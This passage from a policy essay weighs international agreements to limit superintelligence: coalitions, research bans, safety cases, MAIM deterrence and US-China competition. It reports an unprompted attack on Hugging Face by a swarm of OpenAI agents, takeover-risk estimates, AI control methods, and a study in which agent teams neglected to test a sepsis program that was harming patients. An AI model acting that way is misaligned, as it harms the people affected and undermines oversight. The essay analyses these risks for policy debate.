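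A country outside the coalition could not buy new AI chips or the equipment to make them, and the chips it already had would wear out or become obsolete. If it rented chips inside the coalition, inspectors would see what it did with them. Members' citizens and companies could not fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere, so they could not make the research legal by moving a laboratory abroad. Countries that joined could use the coalition's computing for approved purposes. Members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and any of those countries that tried to build superintelligence would face the same Protective Actions as a member.

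Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the coalition to military alliances that former enemies formed against a common threat. The comparison holds only if both powers see superintelligence as a threat to themselves. A government that still saw it as a prize would have good reason to cheat.

MIRI admits that a partial coalition has other weaknesses. A few leading researchers could move to a project outside the coalition and give it much of what it lacks, and companies in other countries could undercut those that pay to comply. Outsiders could also develop methods that need fewer chips, though MIRI thinks this would take many years for a country with little computing power.

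That seems plausible for a country starting with almost no chips. It is less convincing for a rich holdout that has already bought many, and MIRI calls it vital that countries with very large stocks join. Smugglers also evade export controls. Scher and colleagues think they have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American rules. If China joined the coalition, the biggest smuggling route would matter less, but smugglers could still supply a holdout.

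### Banning research

Limiting computing alone would delay more capable AI by only a few years. The computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, and at that rate a training run of 10²² FLOP would match a current run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and better AI chips. An international office would class each kind of work as either banned or controlled, meaning legal under supervision. Members would have to punish banned research and could not help anyone fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing illness, would remain legal.

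In the 2025 talk, Scher calls a ban on AI research "only a little crazy" and lists American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, ideas about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment someone has them. The best-known challenge to that rule, over a magazine's plan to explain the hydrogen bomb, ended in 1979 before the Supreme Court ruled. The government also tried to restrict the release of encryption methods, and the court case people cite for treating code as free speech didn't settle the matter either. In 2014 the United States stopped paying for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but it didn't ban them. At the Asilomar conference in California in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary limits to genetic engineering.

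None of these is a close match for AI research. The strictest rules covered weapons, which governments largely controlled, and the biologists restrained themselves. AI researchers work in private companies and universities around the world and have already published much of what they know. A ban would also need a clear boundary, because a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general-purpose one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves open which research to ban. Researchers who might go to prison would need to know in advance what is banned, but under the draft the international office could move the boundary.

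Scher's 2026 paper instead lists 28 possible ways to check for banned research. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, auditors inside companies, AI systems that search code for signs of banned work, and sting operations. The paper also lists lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. The main difficulty is that research can need very little hardware. Developers came up with about half of the innovations in two recent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less than eight H100-equivalents. The draft leaves clusters of up to twice that size unregistered, and Scher knows of no way to find them all.

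Other facts favour the ban. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret researcher would eventually need more chips. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the field, and many would stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

So the ban would probably slow research a great deal without giving either power much assurance that the other had stopped. It would also get harder to check as AI systems took over the research, since anyone can copy them and smaller ones run on home computers. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement begins. The 2025 draft lets people keep using existing models because, at the time, these didn't seem able to advance the field much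 by themselves. If that has changed, inspectors will have to watch what people do with models as well as how they train them, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive.

### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal would require large sacrifices. People would go without whatever benefits more capable general-purpose models might have brought, the United States would give up its lead, and the AI industry and its investors would lose money. They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race carries a greater risk of authoritarianism.

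Verification could leak secrets as well. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both the United States and China, so an American company training a medium-sized model would have to show Chinese inspectors its methods. Inspectors could not take data away. Foreign inspectors might also get less physical access to sensitive sites such as military data centres, but those are obvious places for a government to hide a forbidden project.

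The authors say there is no political will for such an agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, answers that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change governments' minds. Governments have changed their minds this way before, but that is no reason to expect them to do so in time.

MIRI therefore proposes to start with small steps. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on targets such as power grids, and each would begin tracking the chips on its own territory. Later they would warn each other of major training runs, test verification methods together and negotiate limits. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction* uses the term "Off Switch" for the systems needed to carry out a halt, which governments could build before deciding to use them. Most of these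 early steps would be just as useful under the conditional design. But while governments wait, chips keep spreading, AI methods keep improving, and there is time to build secret sites before inspections begin. If governments act only after a crisis, they may need a stricter agreement than the one MIRI drafted in 2025.

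## The case that holding the line would not be enough

Some critics argue that the main problem would remain even if every state kept the agreement. Many of them still want an agreement.

### Why a delay isn't a solution

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In a March 2023 essay for TIME, he argued that people usually master a technology by making mistakes and trying again, but a serious mistake with superintelligence would leave nobody to try again. He also argued that knowledge of how to make AI powerful is far ahead of knowledge of how to make it safe. On these premises, an agreement that delays the first attempt at superintelligence only postpones the catastrophe unless people use the time to learn how to make that attempt succeed.

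Yudkowsky still wants a very strict treaty. The essay called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky told the New York Times that the book would succeed only if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. On this view, a treaty isn't sufficient, but it is necessary because the first attempt comes sooner without one.

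The obvious reply is that time is valuable if people use it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, has put numbers on this. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, ordered by how much political will there is and how much time it buys for safety work. Charbel Raphael, discussing the post, lists a probability for each situation and the risk that AI systems would take control from people in it:

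| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Chance of this situation | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many states, cooperating closely | 10 years | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading company | 2 to 9 months | 25% | 20% |
| D | A small team inside a company | None specified | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 15% | 75% |

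These are informed guesses, and they don't isolate the effect of having more time. A world that managed Plan A would also spend more on safety and take more care, so the fall from 45 to 7 per cent isn't all due to the ten years. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives an overall risk of about 38 per cent, 20 points of which come from Plan D. Greenblatt therefore thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D. Someone can hold this view and still believe that an agreement would be very valuable.

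The value of a year of delay depends on how people use it. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Some developers hope to shorten the delay needed by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust.

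In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, one commenter suggests using the time an agreement provides to raise human intelligence across the population before anyone builds superintelligence. One of the scenario's authors replies that this is almost impossible within 30 years. If that is right, an agreement meant to hold until then would have to last at least a generation.

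### No accepted test for lifting the threshold

The conditional design depends on safety cases, but there is no accepted way to make one for a system much more capable than today's. The critics conclude that the standard lacks content, because negotiators can't yet specify what a good safety case would contain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, agree that the ideal arrangement might rest on internationally approved safety cases. They used compute thresholds as a stand-in because AI safety was too poorly understood to rely on them.

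A fixed ceiling postpones the problem until someone wants to lift the ceiling. MIRI's draft agreement has unlimited duration. Its exit plan is a fifth stage, in which the world works on the remaining problems, and a sixth, in which it "implements the solutions discovered above". The United States and China could amend the agreement by consensus, and members would hold a review conference every three years. This provides a procedure for lifting the ceiling, but MIRI's suggested conditions don't specify what evidence should persuade researchers that a method works. Either power could also keep the ceiling in place for reasons unrelated to safety.

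*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that engineers in aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. But those engineers can draw on long records of similar machines, which the developer of an unprecedented model lacks. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* collected expert views and found sketches and prototypes, but no consensus on method. Experts thought that developers might be able to make convincing cases for some catastrophic risks in time, but that comprehensive ones were unlikely for at least four years.

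That may be too late. In an interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, says superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving thinks companies' plans for making it safe might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they would still work once systems go from human-level to superhuman. A regulator would need evidence about that transition most.

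Soares has a further worry that would remain even if researchers had plenty of time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes his prediction that people working with AI systems on safety will probably settle on wrong answers. Soares thinks the honest finding would be that anything like modern methods is hopeless, and that people would be unlikely to listen. The parties might then lift the threshold in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

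One reply is that a developer can begin by showing that a model can do useful work safely even if it has bad aims, which is easier than establishing what its aims are. Researchers in *AI control* try to make this possible, for example by restricting what the model can do and checking its output. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident in a safety case of this kind, but a regulator could test one by having a team attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. The method depends on the safeguards being stronger than the model, so it could justify raising a threshold in small steps but would do little to justify removing it.

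Another reply is that the people who eventually lift the ceiling will know more than anyone does now and can write the test themselves. The past treaties that Finke reviewed also lack such a test, so the problem is not unique to AI. Leaving the test to later generations is reasonable if the agreement can last that long.

### One successful violator

The argument that it can't last has three premises:

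1. A dangerous superintelligence threatens people everywhere, whoever builds it.
2. Several states or companies could try to build one in secret.
3. Each has some chance of succeeding in any given year, and monitoring can't reduce that chance to zero.

So the longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is that someone succeeds. Scher uses the first premise to argue that an agreement must cover the whole world, but that premise also means that almost perfect compliance may not be enough.

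An invented example shows how fast the risk adds up. Suppose that five actors are capable of a secret project, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, independently of the others and of earlier years. The chance that nobody has succeeded is then:

after 3 years: 0.98^(5 × 3) = 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 74 per cent

after 20 years: 0.98^(5 × 20) = 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent

The chance that the agreement holds falls below 50 per cent just before the end of the seventh year. A three-year agreement would probably hold and a twenty-year one probably would not, although the risk is the same every year. To give a twenty-year agreement the same 74 per cent chance, the parties would have to cut each actor's yearly risk from 2 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Reducing the number of capable actors would also help. With only two, each still at 2 per cent, a twenty-year agreement would have a 45 per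 cent chance of holding.

A permanent agreement is certain to fail eventually if the yearly risk of failure stays constant, but it may last if that risk keeps shrinking. If each actor's yearly chance of causing it to fail started at 2 per cent and halved every year, the agreement would have an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Whether the risk would shrink is an empirical question. It falls as unmonitored chips wear out and inspectors gain experience, but rises as algorithmic progress makes a secret project cheaper.

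The independence assumption may not hold, because a newly published method, or a flaw in the monitoring system that all parties rely on, could help several violators at once. If the five actors always succeeded or failed together, the twenty-year figure would be 67 per cent, because their five risks would amount to one. Actors also react to each other. A state that suspects a rival of cheating may start its own project, so a single rumour could sharply raise the 2 per cent for everyone. It could also fall after the others caught and punished a cheat.

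The example also treats the 2 per cent as known. Suppose instead that the true figure is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent, and stays the same throughout. The chance of lasting three years hardly changes, at 77 per cent, but the chance of lasting twenty rises from 13 to 51 per cent. The estimate for a long agreement therefore depends much more than the estimate for a short one on assumptions nobody can check in advance.

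The AI Futures Project is more optimistic than the example. A passage quoted in a discussion on its blog puts the chance that a covert project would win at less than 10 per cent in its scenario. If each of five independent actors had a 10 per cent chance of winning over the whole period, the agreement would have a 59 per cent chance of surviving all of them.

The first premise is the most contested. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, the journalist Timothy B. Lee describes a gulf between people who think a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent and those, like him, who don't. If other states could contain a dangerous system built in secret, an agreement could survive a violation, as arms-control agreements have. American and Soviet negotiators counted on having time to offset violations, and the argument is strongest if AI would leave no time to do so.

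### Treating the agreement as a bridge

If long agreements tend to break, the parties could design one to last only as long as they need it. The AI Futures Project describes such an agreement in its "Plan A" scenario, in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. During that decade, developers in several countries slowly build more capable systems and publish their research. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that development would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

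The paper includes a complete shutdown as a serious alternative but doesn't recommend it, partly because a shutdown would probably be unstable. It argues that the parties should make progress while the deal holds. Soares doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a shutdown.

A temporary agreement can also make a later collapse more dangerous. In Plan A, governments restrict new methods but let the world's stock of chips grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* works out what would happen if the deal then broke down. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing makes AI systems improve one another about five times as fast. At that rate, progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033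 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have banned methods ready to use. A single secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared that would be tempted to go first.

So the yearly risk might rise during the period the agreement was meant to cover. If each actor's chance in the invented example started at 2 per cent and rose by one percentage point a year, the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would be 3 per cent instead of 36.

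*Plan A by AI 2040* suggests that the danger may depend less on speed than on how much people have learned about making AI safe. Ten years of successful research could make a fast transition in 2040 safer than a slower one in 2030, but if the delay collapsed in 2033, it would have achieved much less. Forethought leans towards freezing the stock of chips first and letting methods improve slowly. It admits that this has a drawback, because large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to oversee than smaller ones that don't. Its best argument is that governments can add chips later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on.

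If holding the line is meant as a bridge, someone also has to decide when to take the next step. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no actual decision procedures. A date can't replace those procedures, because researchers may not be ready by 2040.

### Many permitted systems acting together

Systems below the threshold could also cause harm, because a regulator usually tests one model at a time while users combine many. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests that a network of specialised AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) might develop general capability even if no single agent had it. Common communication standards would let the agents pass work to one another. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model. An operator could make a group far more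 capable by improving only how its members coordinate, and tests of individual agents would miss the change.

Coordinating many agents is still difficult. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI researchers' finding that even when thousands of agents work in parallel on open mathematical problems, they easily slip into working separately instead of dividing the labour. This is a reason to doubt that a dangerous network would form by accident, but it is less reassuring if a developer sets out to build one.

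There is better evidence that a model's good behaviour may not carry over to a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) asked Anthropic models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the models had to choose how far to favour safety over cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers, all running on the same model.

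With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for single agents. Two other models showed gaps of about 35 points, and the two weakest had gaps of 5 points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A regulator therefore couldn't have used the model's ability, or its results on the other task, to predict how a team would behave.

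Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was harming patients, or to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though the link was much weaker in the news task. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

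The experiment supports the premise that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. It is weak evidence of catastrophic danger, since the teams were small, the tasks forced a trade-off and all the models came from one company. The remedy also suggests that a conditional agreement could respond to this problem by requiring developers to test whole teams and to say who, or what, is responsible for their safety. A ceiling on training would not address the problem, because people can use a team without training anything.

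### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control even if no AI system crossed a threshold or misbehaved in a test. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose much of that income and have less power as consumers and strikers. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

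Their second premise is that competition would push everyone in this direction. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose to one that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies, even if AI improved only in small steps and no system ever tried to seize power. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this.

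A threshold works only if an identifiable event crosses it, and gradual loss of control may never produce one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly observes that this process has no single agent or defining event behind it. Societies would have to manage much of the risk later, through how they adopt AI and how they make sure that people can still meet their needs.

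However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A low ceiling would interrupt that progress. People could still lose jobs to existing models, but those models would no longer improve through ever larger training runs. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to the conditional design, under which a regulator could approve each new model as safe while the approved models together took over more and more work. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could also refuse to lift the ceiling until they had dealt with unemployment and concentrated power. This would give governments time to change their tax and welfare systems, but ending the agreement would then also depend on solving two very hard political problems.

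## The case for national lead and deterrence

Under a shared threshold, each country's safety depends partly on its rivals keeping their word, or being caught in time if they break it. Dario Amodei would rather rely on an American lead over China and negotiate from that position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, would leave restraint to the companies. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence, and think fear of sabotage could hold everyone back without a treaty. If they are right, a rival would attack the country that held the large lead Amodei wants.

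### Lead first, then negotiate

Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which is called *recursive self-improvement*. The second is that over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

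In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

His plan starts with evaluators inside companies, then moves to coordination among democracies and finally to global coordination, though the steps need not come strictly in order. Anthropic has begun the first step alone by giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Companies would need government support for the second step because some agreements to limit the rate of progress raise legal problems. Global coordination would go only as far as compliance can be checked.

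*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that, for the second step, Amodei prefers capability "checkpoints" to limits on computing, which he thinks companies could game more easily. For example, a model able to break out of the usual sealed test environments would need certified alignment properties before release. This is close to the conditional design, applied within a group of friendly countries.

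For the third step, Amodei ranks four possible deals with China. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that testing models before release through a global standards body would be hard to enforce. He thinks a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the American-Soviet SALT agreements on nuclear missiles, is barely possible, and a full pause is unlikely any time soon.

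According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He therefore wants the United States to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wants it to crack down on smuggling, remote use of chips abroad, theft of model weights and *distillation* (training a model on another model's output).

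The condition gives the plan too little time. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in AI research at only a few months. The US could gain only those months by using up its lead, so the rest of the time Amodei hopes for would have to come from slowing China too.

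Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even two years would be too short, and that getting the risk very low would take many years and probably an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway.

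### A speed limit on AI building AI

For years, companies have used AI models to help build better ones, for instance by having them write code that filters training data. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far.

He proposes a waiting period to prevent it. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

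The developer could continue its research with older models during the wait, so the rule would slow the loop without stopping it. It would slow the loop most when progress was fastest. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 75-day wait would keep its best model out of the research for less than half the time. If it finished one every month, its researchers would always be working with a model two or three generations behind its newest.

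Lifland and colleagues modelled the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. They estimate that it would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the wait lasted, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, but the forecasters expect this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime.

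These figures are medians from a forecasting model with very wide uncertainty. They also depend on the assumption about small improvements, because a developer could get round a law that covered only models with "significantly greater" capabilities by making a series of modest upgrades. Lawmakers would have to define how large an improvement counts, so even a speed limit in one country needs a capability threshold.

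### Leaving it to the companies

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's science advisory council. He replied to Anthropic and OpenAI that if they don't want superintelligence, they can simply promise each other not to make it (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Sacks objects to what the companies want in return. He thinks a waiver from competition law would let them "form a cartel". He believes product liability and market pressure already discipline developers, and that an official approval process would replace that liability. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026), he warned that an industry body could begin as voluntary self-regulation, become mandatory, and eventually disadvantage models that anyone can download. In CBS News' *It's up to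 AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described the fear of AI as "becoming a panic".

An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to wait for Beijing or Congress. Companies have already shown some restraint without a treaty. OpenAI cancelled a release over safety concerns, and Anthropic delayed its training run. Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh's December post on the second essay.

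But if a company stops alone, a less careful rival may carry on. Two companies could promise each other to stop, and Sacks thinks they could do so without an antitrust waiver, but an agreement between market leaders to hold back a product resembles what competition law is meant to prevent. Neither approach would bind a Chinese developer. This matters less to Sacks, who thinks the dangers are overblown, than to someone who shares Amodei's fears.

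Product liability is also limited because courts award damages after the harm, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company little extra reason to avoid a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that liability alone isn't enough. The European Union will test part of Sacks's argument from 9 December 2026, when it starts treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. Any early cases are likely to concern ordinary harms, though.

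Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself at all. He notes that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that these supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

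### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from what a government would do if it saw a rival pulling far ahead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state starts a crash programme to build superintelligence before anyone else.
2. Its rival considers both ways this could go. If the first state loses control of the AI, the rival may not survive. If the first state keeps control, it may be strong enough to threaten the rival's survival itself.
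3. The rival therefore tries to disable the project while it still can. It may use covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally bombs or missiles.
4. The first state expects this, so it doesn't start the programme.

They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The likeness is imperfect because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, which is easy to detect. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes its AI project, based on whatever its spies can find out.

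The threat works only if both sides roughly agree on what would provoke an attack and each can see how close the other is to that point. MAIM therefore relies on an unwritten threshold. Each state monitors the others with its own spies, decides alone whether one has crossed the threshold, and responds with sabotage if it has. MIRI's draft agreement also allows cyberattacks and bombing as a last resort, but it provides for written questions and inspections first, and includes a promise not to retaliate.

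The obvious red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Outsiders would have trouble seeing a state cross it, because automating research changes the software a data centre runs but not necessarily its building, power supply or chips. Automation is also a matter of degree, and Amodei describes a range from filtering data to building a successor. A government might therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers if it acted on suspicion.

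*Against racing to AGI* (2025) grants that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down instead of speeding them up, but it raises two main objections. First, threats of sabotage could escalate into war. Second, if developers make their projects very hard to sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce the danger of escalation by saying in advance which projects they would consider destabilising and how they would respond, building data centres far from cities, and using inspections to avoid mistakes. They also argue that no state has to create this standoff, because AI projects are already fairly easy to sabotage.

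The proposed safeguards are sensible, but they require two states to agree on a red line, a scale of responses and a system of inspections. Even if nothing is signed, that is most of an arms-control agreement, which MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary.

The reply about easy sabotage is weaker, because sabotage may not stay easy. Amodei and Parrack both want American companies to protect themselves much better against Chinese spies. Better security would prevent the theft of model weights, but it would also take away China's quieter ways to stop a project. A government that pursues a secure lead therefore undermines the conditions that make deterrence fairly safe.

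### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has a large lead over China in computing power, which Parrack puts at about nine to one. Bauschard cites estimates that it also has more than ten times as many data centres, though counts vary with the definition. These counts support Parrack's figure only roughly because they leave out how many chips each data centre holds.

Chhabra (2025), of Anthropic, told the US Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic therefore describes the task now as largely to avoid wasting the advantage. The company competes with Chinese developers and gains if they fall behind, but some of those developers agree that access to chips matters. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head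 of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

The controls achieve less if a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre abroad, so Amodei called for a crackdown on remote access in his September essay. In his November essay, he backed three chip bills, which Mowshowitz lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

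The lead in research is much shorter, partly because chip scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to get more out of each chip, as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes. Parrack adds that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can steal weights and research secrets or distil American models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) see a more hopeful side to this copying. They argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slow down, Chinese ones will too, because they will have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. If that is right, a month of American restraint would shorten the lead by less than a month.

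Parrack thinks the United States could slow its research without falling behind because its main advantage is in computing power. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to computing power, so the American company is only about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. But it could then match the Chinese company's speed with about 29 per cent (1 ÷ 3.5) of its computing power, leaving the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

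The same reasoning works for countries. Suppose that the United States has nine units of computing and China has one, and that each spends half a unit on research:

(9 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 8.5 ÷ 0.5 = 17

The United States would then have 17 times as much computing left for everything else. The calculation supports a slower pace only while the chip controls hold and China can't copy what the extra American computing produces.

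### Whether companies would spend the lead on safety

Developers with enough of a lead to slow down won't necessarily do so. The writer Scott Alexander defends a "plan C", in which the more careful companies go as fast as they can, build very powerful AI well before anyone else, and then use the extra time to make it safe. They would release it only when less careful rivals were about to catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this is effectively the same as openly racing for dominance. In both cases, people who believe they are the good side speed up now and promise to do the right thing later, and a rival can't tell the two apart until it is time to slow down.

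Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a company's good practices attract staff and customers until its competitors copy them. He says he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to doubt that the extra influence is worth speeding up the field.

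Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence so far, and it is mixed. The company has slowed some of its work to its own disadvantage, but its 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

A single company may not be able to do much more. The nine-to-one advantage belongs to the whole country, while each company can use only its lead over the next American company. Greenblatt's scenarios likewise allow much less time for safety work if the leading company acts alone than if the US government acts. Without a rule that covers all of them, American companies could use up the national lead competing with one another. Amodei's second step is meant to prevent this, and the plan depends more on that step than on the size of the lead over China.

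### Whether China would negotiate from behind

China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". In *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) also reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, thinks Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A ministry's public statement is weak evidence of what it would accept in private, but Xiang has a point. Amodei would keep export controls in place during negotiations, so China would be limiting its AI without getting the chips it most wants.

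In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) write that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China, to push it towards a deal that binds both sides. If they are right, the United States can't both have such a deal and keep its lead for good.

Governments' beliefs about the race may make the lead hard to give up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief, common in Washington, that whoever first builds AI as capable as people wins everything. If the American and Chinese governments both believed this, the United States would not trade its lead away and China could not accept second place. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting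 that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. If so, a larger lead would give the United States more to offer in a deal, but China would have less time to wait for one.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a coalition weakens its claim to make the rules if it writes them to keep others out. It proposes a UN process on verification instead.

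The United States and China have kept talking despite the chip controls. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline demands little of either side, so it is little evidence of whether China would accept limits on its AI while the controls remain. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to protect its lead and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement. That preparation has to start early because a lead of a few months could run out before inspectors are ready.

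## The case that the enforcing power would be a danger in itself

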